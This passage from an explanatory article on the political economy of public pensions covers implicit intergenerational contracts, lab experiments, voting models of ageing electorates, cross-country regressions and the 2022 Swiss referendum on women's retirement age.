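But this depends on voters seeing a new system as a breach of the old contract, and the models do little to explain why they would. In Boldrin and Rustichini's simple game, a pension system can start at any date if everyone expects it to start then. The generation that founds it has paid nothing, so it differs from a generation that broke an earlier contract only in how later voters see it. Cooley and Soares avoid the question by having the first voters choose a constant contribution rate, which later voters can only keep or abandon.

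A government that wanted to restart pensions would probably have to explain why workers should trust its new promise more than the one it had just broken. That seems a serious obstacle, though a smaller one if the old system had been unpopular or if a war or revolution had intervened.

### What the theory leaves open

Having no pension is also an equilibrium. If each generation believes that the next will not pay, even if it pays itself, no generation has a reason to pay first. The same people with the same incomes can therefore end up with a large pension system or none, depending on what they believe about one another. The theory can show that a set of beliefs would sustain itself, but it does not explain how voters came to hold those beliefs.

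The theory also doesn't determine the size of the pension, because voters can make their support conditional on any of a large range of contribution rates, and most such arrangements can usually be stable. In one version of Boldrin and Rustichini's model, the stable paths include one that keeps contributions at the highest rate voters can sustain and another on which they shrink towards zero. To choose among the possibilities, economists may, for example, pick the constant rate that is best for the median voter over the rest of her life, or assume that the generation that starts the system takes all the gains and leaves later ones indifferent between keeping and ending it. Galasso and Profeta report that economists who think a good theory should make sharper predictions have strongly criticized this indeterminacy.

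Governments frequently renegotiate pensions, which is a further difficulty for the theory. In the strict form of the strategy that Cooley and Soares use, any departure from the agreed rule destroys confidence in the system. Yet Czechia is cutting the pension earned for each new year of work and Slovenia is weakening indexation, and voters have not concluded that all pensions are finished. One answer is that the contract sets a rule rather than an amount. Cooley and Soares assume that pensions are a fixed share of workers' average earnings, so pensions can fall with earnings without breaching the contract. This does not explain why confidence survives changes to the rule itself. Voters evidently tolerate some cuts, but the theory gives little indication of how large a cut would count as a breach.

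The theory is also hard to test against the history of pensions, because if the threat works, workers never have to carry it out. A country where workers pay because they fear losing their own pensions may look exactly like one where they pay out of habit or affection for their parents.

### Bundling pensions with benefits for workers

A government can rely less on workers' expectations of future benefits if they get some of the money immediately. Suppose three workers earn 50 each, a fourth earns 250, and there is one retiree. A tax of 10% raises 40. If all of it goes to the retiree and the workers expect nothing later, the four workers outvote the retiree and reject the tax. If the government instead divides the 40 equally among the five people, everybody gets 8. The three low-paid workers each paid 5, so they gain 3 and join the retiree in voting for the tax.

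Many real systems combine benefits in this way. Payroll taxes often pay for unemployment benefits or health care as well as pensions, and US Social Security also covers disabled workers and the families of workers who die. A 30-year-old worker may value this protection highly even if she doubts she will ever get a retirement pension.

Bundling works only as long as voters cannot separate the parts. The low-paid workers in the example would do even better by cutting out the retiree and dividing the 40 among the four workers, 10 each. They might not do so because they expect to be old one day, but then their choice again depends partly on what they expect later voters to do. Bundling probably makes a pension system easier to sustain without removing the need for trust, because workers have less to lose if later generations do not pay them.

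### Vetoes and constitutions

Retirees would need less goodwill from workers if they could block cuts. In a 1989 model by Hansson and Stuart, as Galasso and Profeta explain it, legislation is a contract among the living generations, and the elderly can block any change that would make them worse off. Costas Azariadis and Vincenzo Galasso compare such a veto with majority voting in *Fiscal Constitutions* (2002). In their veto model, workers propose a contribution rate, and retirees choose between it and the existing rate. If the existing rate gives retirees 40 and workers propose 20, retirees keep the 40. Workers have less reason to fear losing their own pensions, because they will hold the veto when they are old.

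Azariadis and Galasso find that the veto also reduces the indeterminacy by ruling out paths on which contribution rates rise and fall in cycles, and paths on which the economy builds up wastefully large amounts of capital. Constitutions do not give the elderly a veto over pension policy, so Azariadis and Galasso also consider a version in which voters choose in every period between simple majority rule and a veto. The possibility of a veto rules out some outcomes even if voters never grant one.

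If a simple majority can grant retirees a veto over pension cuts, a simple majority can presumably take it away, and retirees again depend on what workers expect. A veto adds protection only if it is harder to repeal than an ordinary pension law. Many political systems have general rules that make large changes difficult, such as requiring two chambers to agree.

In earlier simulations of the United States, Cooley and Soares found that the baby boom would lead voters to end Social Security if they could abandon it immediately. With the same population, the system would never collapse if voters first had to honour existing obligations to retirees. Workers would then lose their own benefits by abolishing pensions and still have to pay for their parents'.

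### Altruism

Workers may also pay because they care about the old. The low-paid workers in Tabellini's model vote for pensions without expecting anything in return, so a system like this needs no threat of punishment and is much less vulnerable to pessimism about the future.

Hansson and Stuart's model has stronger altruism, which gives people a reason to save too little if they know that the young will help them when they are old. Everyone could be better off if people set aside more for old age, and a public pension can achieve this, so all generations may agree to introduce one. But under majority voting, the young would only vote for a pension that replaces the help they already give, which would be too small. In this model, the better outcome is possible because the elderly have a veto.

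### What people do in laboratory versions of the game

Economists have tested these ideas by paying people to play the part of successive generations. Offerman and colleagues recruited 77 people at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and put them in lines. When her turn came, each player saw all the earlier choices and decided once whether to pay the person before her. The payoffs were those in Hammond's game above, in Dutch guilders, and the instructions labelled the options only as A and B. After each choice there was a 90% chance that another player would follow, so nobody knew who would be last. Before playing, everyone also wrote down what they would choose at any position in the line, given any history of choices.

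Of these people, 39 received no advice. The other 38 read a recommendation to follow the grim trigger strategy, with an explanation of why it would be in everybody's interest. Without advice, players paid in only 5 of 31 choices, or 16%. With it, they paid in 11 of 30, or 37%. There were only four lines of players in each condition, and the difference was marginally significant. The written strategies show why the advice did not help more:

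| Written strategy | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 28 | 16 |
| Always pay | 5 | 2 |
| Recommended grim trigger | – | 8 |
| Own version of a trigger strategy | 2 | 12 |
| Other | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 38 |

Hardly anyone came up with a trigger strategy unprompted. The advice persuaded many people to base their choice on what others had done, but 42% still planned to refuse whatever happened. The published version, *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), is more pessimistic about the advice and reports that most subjects still used safe strategies that ignored earlier choices.

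The researchers then ran a million computer simulations with the written strategies in random order. Without advice, about 18% of choices were to pay, regardless of the place in the line. With advice, the share started at 37% but soon fell to 7%. Advice reduced payment in the long run because a player who always refused eventually came up, and everyone using the grim trigger strategy then refused for good. When the researchers replaced the grim strategy with one that copied the previous player, the share still fell to 9%. A strategy that punished refusers but not those who punished them raised the share to 23% on average.

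Players were also less willing to punish than the theory implies. Five times, a player who had written down the grim trigger strategy paid in the actual game when that strategy required her to refuse. Offerman and colleagues suspect that some players realised how harsh the strategy was only when they had to apply it. The trigger strategies that players devised themselves usually did not end payment for ever after a single refusal.

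These results count against the idea that people naturally adopt the strategies in the models. They are weaker evidence about whether pension systems can survive, because one person in the experiment could break the chain of payments, while an electorate decides by majority. Suppose retirees cast a fifth of the votes and all support pensions. If workers split like the players who received advice, about two-thirds of voters would be willing to keep a pension that earlier generations had paid for. If workers split like the players without advice, support would be at most 43%, and the pension would lose. Explanation and habit may therefore matter a great deal, and real voters have far more of both than players who had known the rules for an hour.

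Other experiments found more generosity, but little sign that fear of punishment was the reason. *Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments*, a 1995 discussion paper, varied whether later players could see and reward what earlier ones had done. Voluntary transfers were fairly high even among experienced players, and the ability to monitor others made little difference. Players showed only weak signs of rewarding generosity towards the previous generation. If the implicit contract were the main reason for paying, hiding earlier players' choices should have reduced transfers sharply.

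*Transfers and the effect of monitoring in an overlapping-generations experiment* (Van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues, 1998) also studied such transfers, in a game with a fixed end. Strictly speaking, selfish players should pay nothing in such a game, as Offerman and colleagues point out, so it cannot test whether a trigger strategy works. Players did not become more cooperative as they repeated the game. Real voters have even less opportunity to learn by repetition, because they find out only once whether the next generation will support them, and by then it is too late to vote differently as workers.

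*Intergenerational Transfers and Private Savings* (van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues, 1997) reports another experiment, in which players could save for themselves instead of trusting the next generation. The players gradually opted out of the transfers. A worker in a compulsory pension system cannot opt out on her own, however little she trusts later voters. A majority would have to agree to let her out, and that majority would have to include people who have already paid in for most of their working lives.

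## Should an ageing electorate want larger or smaller pensions?

Ageing affects workers' support for pensions in two opposite ways. With fewer workers per retiree, each contribution buys a smaller pension, so voters of any given age have less reason to pay. Economists call this the economic effect of ageing. The political effect is that the median voter gets older and has fewer contributions left to make before she collects, which gives her more reason to support pensions.

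Suppose people retire at 65 and die at 80, and every worker pays 1 a year. With three workers per retiree, a median voter of 45 will pay 20 more and receive 45, or 2.25 for every 1 she pays. If there are only two workers per retiree, a voter of 45 still pays 20 but receives only 30, or 1.5 for every 1. But by then the median voter might be 55. She has only 10 left to pay and also receives 30, or 3 for every 1, and she gets it sooner. With these numbers, the effect of an older median voter outweighs the effect of fewer workers per retiree, but other plausible numbers give the opposite result.

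### A shrinking population in the three-generation example

In the earlier three-generation example, a payment of 1 in middle age brings back (1 + *n*)(2 + *n*), where *n* is the growth from one 20-year generation to the next. If generations shrink, *n* is negative:

| Each generation compared with the last | Middle-aged voter gets back | Yearly return | Old share of voters | Vote if capital earns 2% |
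|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 2.00 | 3.5% | 33% | Pension wins |
| A quarter smaller | 1.31 | 1.4% | 43% | Pension loses |
| 40% smaller | 0.96 | −0.2% | 51% | Pension wins |

Ageing can first destroy majority support for a pension and then restore it. Voters reject the pension when each generation is between about 18% and 38% smaller than the last. If each is 25% smaller, for example, the middle-aged would do better by investing in capital, so they join the young and outvote the old. If each is 40% smaller, the pension is a very poor investment for every worker, but the old are a majority and can pass it alone.

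Around 2000, Germans were having about seven children for every ten adults (Sinn and Uebelmesser, 2002, *Pensions and the path to gerontocracy in Germany*). If parents are about 30 when their children are born, each 20-year generation is roughly a fifth smaller than the last. This would put Germany just inside the range where the pension loses, before counting immigration and wage growth, which both improve the return.

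But the example probably exaggerates the economic effect. With only three ages, the median voter stays middle-aged as her return worsens, and then suddenly becomes old. In a real electorate, the median voter gets a little older every year.

### Simulations for six countries

In *Lessons for an ageing society*, Galasso and Profeta (2004) built a model with adults of every age from 18 to 95 and fitted it to six countries. People in the model decide how much to save and vote once on a permanent contribution rate. Galasso and Profeta argue that repeated votes would give the same result if voters punished breaches of the implicit contract.

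They adjusted two features of people's preferences, their dislike of risk and the value they place on the future, until the model matched each country in two respects. It had to have the right amount of capital relative to output, and the median voter's favourite contribution rate had to equal the actual rate around 2000. This rate includes any subsidy from general taxes, which is why Italy's is 38% when its legal rate was 32.7%. They then put in forecasts for 2050 of survival, population growth, productivity growth and the median voter's age, and calculated which rate she would choose:

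| | Median voter's age, 2000 and 2050 | Rate around 2000 | 2050, same retirement age | 2050, retirement at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 47, 56 | 22.4% | 31.3% | 19.7% |
| Germany | 46, 55 | 23.8% | 37.7% | 32.6% |
| Italy | 44, 56 | 38.0% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Spain | 44, 57 | 21.3% | 45.5% | 40.7% |
| United Kingdom | 45, 53 | 14.5% | 33.2% | 31.1% |
| United States | 47, 53 | 9.7% | 21.6% | 18.3% |

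If people keep retiring at the same age, the contribution rate rises in all six countries. The replacement rate rises only in the United Kingdom and the United States, which age more slowly. It falls in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, in Italy from 74% to 56%, because the extra contributions have to pay for many more pensions. An ageing electorate may therefore vote for a larger pension system and still get smaller pensions.

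To separate the two effects, Galasso and Profeta also ran the model for 2050 with the median voter's age held at its 2000 level. Germany's contribution rate then fell by 8.8 points and Spain's by 12.7. The older median voter added 22.7 points in Germany and 36.9 in Spain, so both rates rose overall. In France, the United Kingdom and the United States, the rate rose even with the median voter's age unchanged. People there expected to live longer and so wanted to move more money into old age, which outweighed the modest fall in the return. About half of the American increase occurred without any change in the median voter's age.

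Later retirement reduces the contribution rate in every country, by about 1.5 percentage points on average for each extra year of work. The median voter pays for more years and collects for fewer, and in the simulations this outweighs the improved support ratio, which would normally make pensions more attractive. Except in the United States, replacement rates are still higher than they would be without later retirement, because fewer retirees share the money.

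In another set of simulations, people could respond to higher contributions by working less. This reduced the simulated rate for 2050 from 45.5% to 37.5% in Spain and from 50% to 46.2% in Italy. But in France the rate rose to 39%, because ageing increased the capital stock and therefore wages, which kept people at work.

The model is better evidence about the direction of political pressure than about its size. Voters' preferences in the model were chosen to make it fit the year 2000, so the fit does not show that real voters reason this way. In the discussion published with the paper, the economist Richard Disney called the simulated rates implausible because they are higher than ageing alone would require to pay for existing pensions. Another economist, Tullio Jappelli, objected that ageing is gradual and common to most countries, while pension reforms are occasional and differ between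 countries. Galasso replied that the model describes long-run pressures and was not meant to predict reforms.

The simulated rise in contribution rates has so far not happened in the United States or Germany. The legal rate in the United States is still 12.4%, as it was when the paper appeared, and Germany's has fallen from 19.5% to 18.6%. The comparison is rough because legal rates leave out subsidies from general taxes, and American pension spending has already reached about 15% of taxable wages. Rates could still rise by 2050, but to reach the simulated German rate, voters would have to accept an increase of about 14 percentage points from the 2000 level, most of it in the next 24 years.

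### When more of the tax goes to retirees

The economists Assaf Razin, Efraim Sadka and Phillip Swagel argued in 2002 that ageing may lead voters to choose lower taxes and smaller benefits. In their model, people work for one period and are retired in the next. A flat tax on wages pays for an equal cash grant to everyone, young or old. Today's vote does not affect later votes, so workers ignore the grant they will get in retirement when they vote on the tax. They support it only if the grant they get now exceeds what they pay.

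Suppose three workers earn 50 each and a fourth earns 130. A tax of 10% raises 28, which is shared equally among workers and retirees. With one retiree, everybody gets 5.6, and the low-paid workers, who each paid 5, vote for the tax, as in the earlier bundling example. With two retirees, everybody gets only 4.67. The low-paid workers now lose from the tax, so all four workers vote against it and outvote the two retirees. Razin and his colleagues call the money that goes from workers to retirees a "fiscal leakage", and ageing increases it.

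The political effect exists in this model too. Each additional retiree votes for higher taxes, so the deciding vote passes to a lower-paid worker, who gains more from redistribution. The theory alone does not determine which effect is stronger, but it implies that taxes jump once retirees outnumber workers, because retirees pay no tax on wages and want the largest grant possible.

To find out which effect is stronger in practice, they used 330 observations from the United States and 12 European countries between 1965 and 1992. They compared each country with itself over time and controlled for unemployment, economic growth, trade, inequality and the share of people working for the government. When the dependency ratio was one percentage point higher, the tax rate on labour was about 0.4 percentage points lower and real transfers per person were about 7% lower.

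These results fit the leakage argument, but the dependency ratio used is the share of the whole population outside the labour force, which includes children and working-age adults without jobs as well as the old. The average ratio in these countries fell from 58% in 1970 to 54% in 1991, while the average labour tax rate rose from 30% to 41%. In the regression, the fall in the ratio accounts for about 1.5 points of this increase.

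### Elections in which every vote counts

The median-voter method gives no weight to retirees' wishes if the median voter is a worker. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt (2007), in *The Future of Social Security*, replace it with probabilistic voting, in which people also care about things other than pensions, such as a candidate's ideology. A candidate who offers any group slightly more then wins slightly more of its votes. Candidates therefore consider every group's welfare, giving more weight to larger groups and to groups whose votes respond more strongly to what they are offered.

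Nobody in this model votes for pensions out of fear of punishment by later workers. Policy depends only on economic and demographic conditions at the time, and workers assume that future elections will work in the same way. Retirees want pensions very much, while workers oppose them less strongly than their contributions would suggest, because pensions reduce saving and so raise the return on workers' own capital. Candidates compromise on a contribution rate of

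*τ = [ω(1 − α) − ν(1 + αβ)α] ÷ [(1 − α)(ω + ν(1 + αβ))]*

where *ν* is the number of young people per old person, *ω* is the political weight of one retiree relative to one worker, *α* is the share of national income that goes to capital, and *β* is the value people place on consumption 30 years later relative to consumption now. If the formula gives a negative number, the rate is zero. The rate rises when *ν* falls, both because there are fewer workers to please and because a given pension per retiree takes more from each of them.

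For the United States, Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt use *α* = 0.2815 and *β* = 0.447, and set *ω* at 0.918 so that the model produces the actual rate in 2000. The formula gives 12.4% with about 1.38 young people per old person and about 16% with 1.24, which is roughly the rate they predict for 2050. The increase is much smaller than in Galasso and Profeta's simulations. It would still not pay for all the benefits in current law, so Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt also expect some cuts.

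In this model, the pension as a share of the wage is *τν*. With the same values of the other parameters, this share rises as population growth slows and the population ages, and it begins to fall only when each generation is more than about a quarter smaller than the last.

The model tracked the rise in the American payroll tax rate between 1970 and 2000 fairly well, but its predictions of 13.9% for 2010 and 14.3% for 2020 were too high. Congress has left the rate at 12.4%. The model leaves out Social Security's reserves, which have let Congress put off a decision, so a better test will come when the reserves run out.

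### Why the models disagree

The models differ most on what a worker gains by voting for a higher contribution rate. In Galasso and Profeta's simulations, the vote also sets the pension she will receive, so a 55-year-old voter gets a much better deal than a 45-year-old. In the model of Razin and his colleagues, she gets only this year's grant, so being close to retirement gives her no reason to support the tax. Ageing then affects the vote only by changing how well paid the deciding worker is. An ageing electorate should therefore support higher contributions more if workers can secure their own pensions by paying now than if each vote settles only that year's benefits.

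A model's prediction also depends on how many age groups it has. As Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt point out, a realistic amount of ageing does not change the median voter's generation in a model with two or three generations, so only the economic effect is left. Such models usually predict lower contributions, which does not fit the historical growth of pensions. In models with a separate group for every year of age, the median voter can get older, and these models tend to predict higher contributions.

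Demand for pensions also depends on why the population is ageing. Jaume Ventura, who also discussed Galasso and Profeta's 2004 paper, noted that longer lives give people more years of retirement to pay for, which can increase their demand for pensions. Fewer births reduce the return on pension contributions without lengthening anyone's retirement. He thought the paper gave too much weight to longer lives, which made it easier to find that pensions would grow. This criticism is stronger now because birth rates have turned out lower than forecast.

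*How does ageing affect the welfare state?* (Galasso and Profeta, 2007) treats pensions and cash benefits for the young as separate programmes. Ageing reduces the return on pensions but not on the cash benefits, so the economic effect is stronger where pensions make up more of the budget.

It is also stronger in their model when pensions are flat. Suppose a worker earns 70, the average wage is 100 and the contribution rate is 10%. If the support ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, a flat pension falls by 5, from 20 to 15, while a pension tied to her own wage falls by 3.5, from 14 to 10.5. Ageing is therefore more likely to enlarge systems such as Germany's, which tie pensions closely to earnings, though this result also requires flat pensions to discourage work enough.

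### When could older Germans block a reform?

Hans-Werner Sinn and Silke Uebelmesser compared the two effects using a reform that would cut Germany's contribution rate by one percentage point in every year from 2001, with matching cuts in pensions. For each year, they calculated an "indifference age", much like Bohn's break-even age. Voters younger than this would gain from the reform and older ones would lose, so a majority would gain as long as the indifference age was above the median age of voters.

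The economic effect raises the indifference age, because pensions become a worse deal for more workers. But in Sinn and Uebelmesser's projections, it rose by only three years between 2000 and 2030, and the median age rose faster, overtaking it around 2015. In 2012, 51.4% of eligible voters would still have gained from the reform. By 2018, 53% would have lost. Sinn and Uebelmesser concluded that Germany would then be a "gerontocracy", in which the old could use their majority to make the young pay more.

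The date depends heavily on the details of the calculation. An earlier version, *When Will the Germans Get Trapped in their Pension System?* (Sinn and Uebelmesser, 2001), put the end of the majority for reform at 2023. The later version assumes that all age groups vote at the same rate. Older people usually vote at higher rates, which would make the date earlier. Both versions assume that people know whether they would gain from reform and vote accordingly.

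Their calculation also shows why a government may have to cut pensions already promised to people in or near retirement to win young workers' support for reform. If a reform fully protected current pensions while moving new savings into a fund, workers would have to pay for both, so they would vote against it. Retirees would have no reason to care either way.

Pensioners do not need to be a majority to block such a reform if older workers join them. Sanderson and Scherbov (2007), in *A Near Electoral Majority of Pensioners*, projected how many people of voting age would be 65 or over, and how far the median person would be from that age:

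| | Share aged 65 or over, 2000 | Share in 2050 | Years from median age to 65, 2000 | Years in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20% | 39% | 18.8 | 7.3 |
| Japan | 22% | 46% | 15.8 | 2.4 |
| United States | 17% | 29% | 21.7 | 14.5 |

Pensioners could not outvote everyone else in any of the three countries. But in Japan, most voters would be pensioners or within two and a half years of becoming pensioners. Giving parents an extra vote for each child would only reduce pensioners' share of the German vote in 2050 from 39% to 33%, because there would be so few children.

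Pimpertz and Schueler report in *The interplay of economic reasoning, voter preferences and party manifestos* that the German median voter is already 52. They also report that the public would rather pay higher contributions than accept lower pensions or later retirement, and that party programmes seem to follow this preference. In December 2025 the German parliament passed another pension package. Adolph (2025) criticised it in *The gerontocracy strikes again* as favouring the old at the expense of younger and future generations.

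This fits Sinn and Uebelmesser's prediction, but selfishness among older voters is not the only possible explanation. The economist Zareh Asatryan, quoted in ZEW's *Lowering the Voting Age to 16 Is Not the Silver Bullet*, says that people care about other generations and that this altruism has grown in Germany and Europe in recent decades. Altruism could lead the young to accept higher contributions to help their parents, or the old to accept cuts to help their children.

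### Why majorities may set the retirement age too low

Voters divide differently over raising the retirement age than over raising contributions. A higher contribution rate costs a worker of 20 much more than a worker of 40, who will pay it for 20 fewer years, but raising the retirement age by six months makes both work six months longer. The sharpest conflict over the retirement age is therefore between workers and people who have already retired.

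Wigger (2025) argues in *Why the Statutory Retirement Age Is Too Low in a Democracy* that workers choose too low a retirement age because they ignore what current pensioners would gain from a higher one. Suppose 200 workers pay 20 each and 100 retirees receive 40 each. If a later retirement age keeps two people at work who would otherwise have retired, 202 workers support 98 retirees, and the pension rises to about 41.2. People who have already retired get the increase without extra work, because grandfathering exempts them from returning to their jobs.

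Workers weigh the higher pay and future pension from retiring later against the loss of free time. At the retirement age they prefer, the two almost balance, so raising it slightly harms them very little. Pensioners gain much more than workers lose. Wigger shows that a tax on pensioners could compensate the workers and still leave both groups better off. Without such compensation, a majority of workers will vote against the increase.

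This result depends on strong assumptions. In the model, everybody of the same age earns the same wage and retires at the legal age, and wage growth does not change how long people want to work. All workers can therefore agree on one retirement age. Pimpertz and Schueler, by contrast, find that younger contributors in Germany are more willing to accept later retirement. The contribution rate in the model is also fixed, so the extra money goes into pensions. If a government used that money to lower contributions instead, current pensioners would gain nothing and workers would need less compensation.

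The basic conflict probably persists under more realistic conditions. Wigger cites evidence from 2023 that people become significantly more supportive of raising the retirement age once they have reached it. Ageing may therefore make it easier to pass a reform that requires others to work longer, even as it makes existing pensions harder to cut.

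## Have older electorates obtained larger pensions?

As electorates in rich countries have aged, pension budgets have grown, but there is little sign that each retiree gets a larger pension as a result. A pension budget grows with the number of retirees even if nobody changes the rules, so the pension per retiree is a better measure of older voters' political power than total spending.

Suppose 15% of a country's people are pensioners and the average pension is 40% of GDP per person. Pensions then cost 6% of GDP. If the share of pensioners rises to 25% under the same rules, pensions cost 10% of GDP. If parliament also cuts the average pension to 32% of GDP per person, they cost 8%. Spending as a share of GDP has then risen by a third, although the average pension has fallen by a fifth relative to GDP per person.

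### What happens to spending and to each pension

Researchers usually test the effect of ageing by comparing each country in a group with itself at different dates over several decades. This removes the influence of lasting differences between countries, such as Italy having a much larger pension system than the United States.

Breyer and Craig compared pension spending with the median voter's age in 20 OECD countries at ten-year intervals between 1960 and 1990. They found that spending was 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of GDP higher for each additional year of the median voter's age, according to Hollanders and Koster's *Aging and the Politics of the Welfare State* (2013). Benefits per retiree were also higher, but not significantly. Tepe and Vanhuysse later studied 18 democracies from 1980 to 2002, using the dependency ratio instead of the median voter's age. They also found that ageing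 raised total spending, but that benefits per retiree stagnated or fell.

Hollanders and Koster ran their own test twice, on data from 30 OECD countries at five-year intervals. They had no count of retirees, so they divided pension spending by the number of people over 64. They also had to use the median age of the whole population, including children, instead of that of voters.

In the first version, *The Graying of the Median Voter* (2011), Hollanders and Koster used data from 1980 to 2005 and found that each additional year of median age lowered benefits per retiree by about 5% but had no significant effect on total spending. In the second version, they extended the data to 2010 and separated the effect of median age from that of the dependency ratio. An additional year of median age now raised benefits per retiree by about 3%, but this effect was not significant. The estimate thus changed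 from clearly negative to weakly positive, although the data were similar.

| Study | Period | Measure of ageing | Total pension spending | Benefit per retiree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breyer and Craig | 1960–1990 | Median age | Higher | No significant effect |
| Tepe and Vanhuysse | 1980–2002 | Dependency ratio | Higher | Unchanged or lower |
| Hollanders and Koster, first version | 1980–2005 | Median age | No significant effect | Lower |
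| Hollanders and Koster, second version | 1980–2010 | Median age | No significant effect | No significant effect |

None of these studies found that an older electorate significantly raised the pension per retiree. But the second Hollanders and Koster estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.6% to a rise of about 7% for each additional year of median age. For a five-year increase, the interval extends from a 3% fall to a 36% rise. Many countries lacked data for some years, so the estimate uses only 105 observations from 22 countries.

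The dependency ratio has a much more reliable effect on total spending. In the first version, each additional older person per 100 people of working age raised pension spending by 0.2 points of GDP. On average, the countries in the data spent 6.2% of GDP on pensions and had about 22 older people per 100 of working age, which is nearly 0.3 points per older person. Additional retirees therefore seem to have cost less than existing ones, which suggests that pensions fell somewhat relative to the size of the economy. The comparison is rough because the two figures do not cover exactly the same countries.

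In their second version, Hollanders and Koster also say that the dependency ratio raises the generosity of individual pensions, but their regression table shows a negative effect. That effect loses significance in all four of their alternative specifications, so it is not good evidence in either direction.

Trade unions had a clearer effect than the median voter's age. A country where union membership was 10 percentage points higher spent about 0.4 percentage points of GDP more on pensions, although this result also weakened in one of the checks. Hollanders and Koster suggest that strong unions bargain for higher pensions for their current and former members.

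They also cite Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, who found that democracies spend no more on public pensions than other countries. If retirees obtained their pensions mainly through elections, democracies would presumably spend more.

### The dispute over falling benefits

Razin, Sadka and Swagel found that ageing lowers taxes and transfers, and several researchers responded. Szymańska's *Demographic change and social expenditure* (2025) reports that Bryant reanalysed the same data in 2003, splitting their broad dependency ratio into children, people over 65 and working-age adults outside the labour force. Transfers per person were lower where there were more children, but higher where there were more old people.

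Disney (2007) replaced both measures, using data from 21 OECD countries. He measured ageing by the number of older people relative to the working-age population, or alternatively by the number of pensioners per worker. He measured the welfare state by labour taxes as a share of GDP and by the contribution rate for public pensions. With these measures, ageing enlarged the welfare state.

Hollanders and Koster summarise two further objections from Sanz and Velázquez (2007). First, Razin and his colleagues used a static model, in which this year's spending does not depend on last year's. Pension spending changes slowly because governments rarely rewrite all the rules at once, so Sanz and Velázquez included earlier spending in their own model. Second, the transfers in the original study included unemployment benefits, which rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with old voters.

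Shelton's 2008 re-estimate was less decisive. When he counted only people over 64 as dependants, ageing significantly raised transfers per person in one specification but had no significant effect in a more elaborate one.

These replies make it unlikely that ageing shrinks the welfare state as a whole, but they do not show that retirees have become more powerful. Transfers per person and contribution rates both rise when a country pays the same pension to more retirees.

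The most recent of these studies, by Szymańska, covers 36 OECD countries from 1999 to 2022, in three-year averages. Each additional person over 65 per 100 people of working age raised public social spending by about 0.44% of GDP. The effect was similar when she controlled for unemployment and economic growth, and rose to about 0.6% with another statistical method. The effect is large, but her measure covers all social spending, including health care and benefits for the young. In the average OECD country, pensions alone cost about 0.3% of GDP for each older person per 100 of working age. Unchanged pension rules and the higher cost of health care in old age could therefore account for most or all of the increase, even if older voters had no influence.

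### Why the studies disagree, and what they cannot identify

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Total spending almost always rises with the dependency ratio, but the results for individual pensions are weaker and change with the method. They depend especially on how researchers treat trends that all countries share. Hollanders and Koster's first version includes year effects, which remove any change common to all countries at a given date. Since nearly all rich countries were ageing, year effects also remove much of the ageing. Without them, the negative effect on individual benefits was no longer significant, but total spending rose significantly, by about 0.26 points of GDP per year of median age. However, leaving out year effects can wrongly attribute other changes from the same period to ageing, so neither choice is clearly right.

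A deeper problem is that ageing makes pensions more expensive as well as making voters older. Suppose rising costs would have led a parliament to cut the average pension from 40% of the average wage to 30%, but an older electorate persuaded it to stop at 36%. Older voters averted more than half of the cut, yet a researcher would see an ageing country with falling pensions. To measure the voters' influence, she would need to know how far pensions would have fallen under a younger electorate facing the same costs. Controlling for the dependency ratio helps, but the ratio moves so closely with the median age that about a hundred observations can hardly separate their effects.

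Pension spending per person over 64 is also a flawed measure of individual pensions. It makes a country look more generous if it pays many people who retire at 60. If the country then raises the retirement age to 65, its measured generosity falls even though nobody's monthly payment has changed. Since reforms often spare current retirees, a large cut in future retirees' pensions may take decades to appear in the data.

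Some theories in which older voters decide pension policy predict that ageing lowers individual pensions, so even a precise finding that it does would not refute them. Hollanders and Koster test a prediction from a well-known textbook by Persson and Tabellini that an older median voter obtains a larger pension per retiree. But Galasso and Profeta's simulations predicted higher contribution rates together with lower replacement rates in four of their six countries. In a model by Breyer and Stolte, the retired hold all the political power and individual pensions still fall as the population ages. The retirees would like to take more, but workers respond to higher contributions by working less, and above a certain rate, further increases reduce total revenue. The cost of ageing therefore falls partly on workers and partly on retirees.

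### How Swiss voters of different ages chose

Referendums on pensions avoid some of these problems. Most electorates choose between parties with positions on many issues, but Swiss voters can accept or reject a single pension law. After each national vote, the polling institute gfs.bern surveys about 3,000 eligible voters for the federal government.

In September 2022, Swiss voters raised the retirement age for women from 64 to 65, the same as for men. The measure passed with 50.57% of the vote, after similar plans had failed in 2004 and 2017, according to DW's *Swiss back increase in women's retirement age* (2022). It depended on a second measure, an increase in value-added tax to help finance pensions, which passed with 55%. The survey results in gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse September 2022* (2022) show how much support for the later retirement age depended on the oldest voters. The table also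 gives turnout in March 2024, from gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse März 2024* (2024):

| Age | In favour of the later age for women, 2022 | Turnout, September 2022 | Turnout, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 45% | 40% | 43% |
| 30–39 | 41% | 41% | 43% |
| 40–49 | 47% | 45% | 53% |
| 50–59 | 39% | 53% | 61% |
| 60–69 | 49% | 61% | 69% |
| 70 and over | 70% | 70% | 75% |

People over 70 were the only age group with a majority in favour, and were also the most likely to vote. The journalist Bayron Schwyn reported a similar pattern in a separate breakdown, in which 67% of voters over 65 supported the reform and more than 55% of those aged 35 to 64 opposed it.

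The difference was largest among women. 25% of women under 40 voted for the reform, compared with 58% of those over 65, who would not have to work the additional year. Among men, whose retirement age did not change, 63% of the younger group and 72% of the older group voted for it. This fits the earlier argument that people are more likely to support a later retirement age once it no longer applies to them.

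But self-interest explains only part of the result. Men under 40 were far more favourable than women of the same age, and gfs.bern had never recorded such a large gap between the sexes. Opponents most often objected that women should get equal pay before they had to work longer. Supporters most often cited equal treatment of men and women, and only about 5% said they wanted to secure their own pensions. The over-70s also supported the tax increase, part of which they would pay. They may have been generous towards younger people, or they may have thought a safer pension was worth a small tax.

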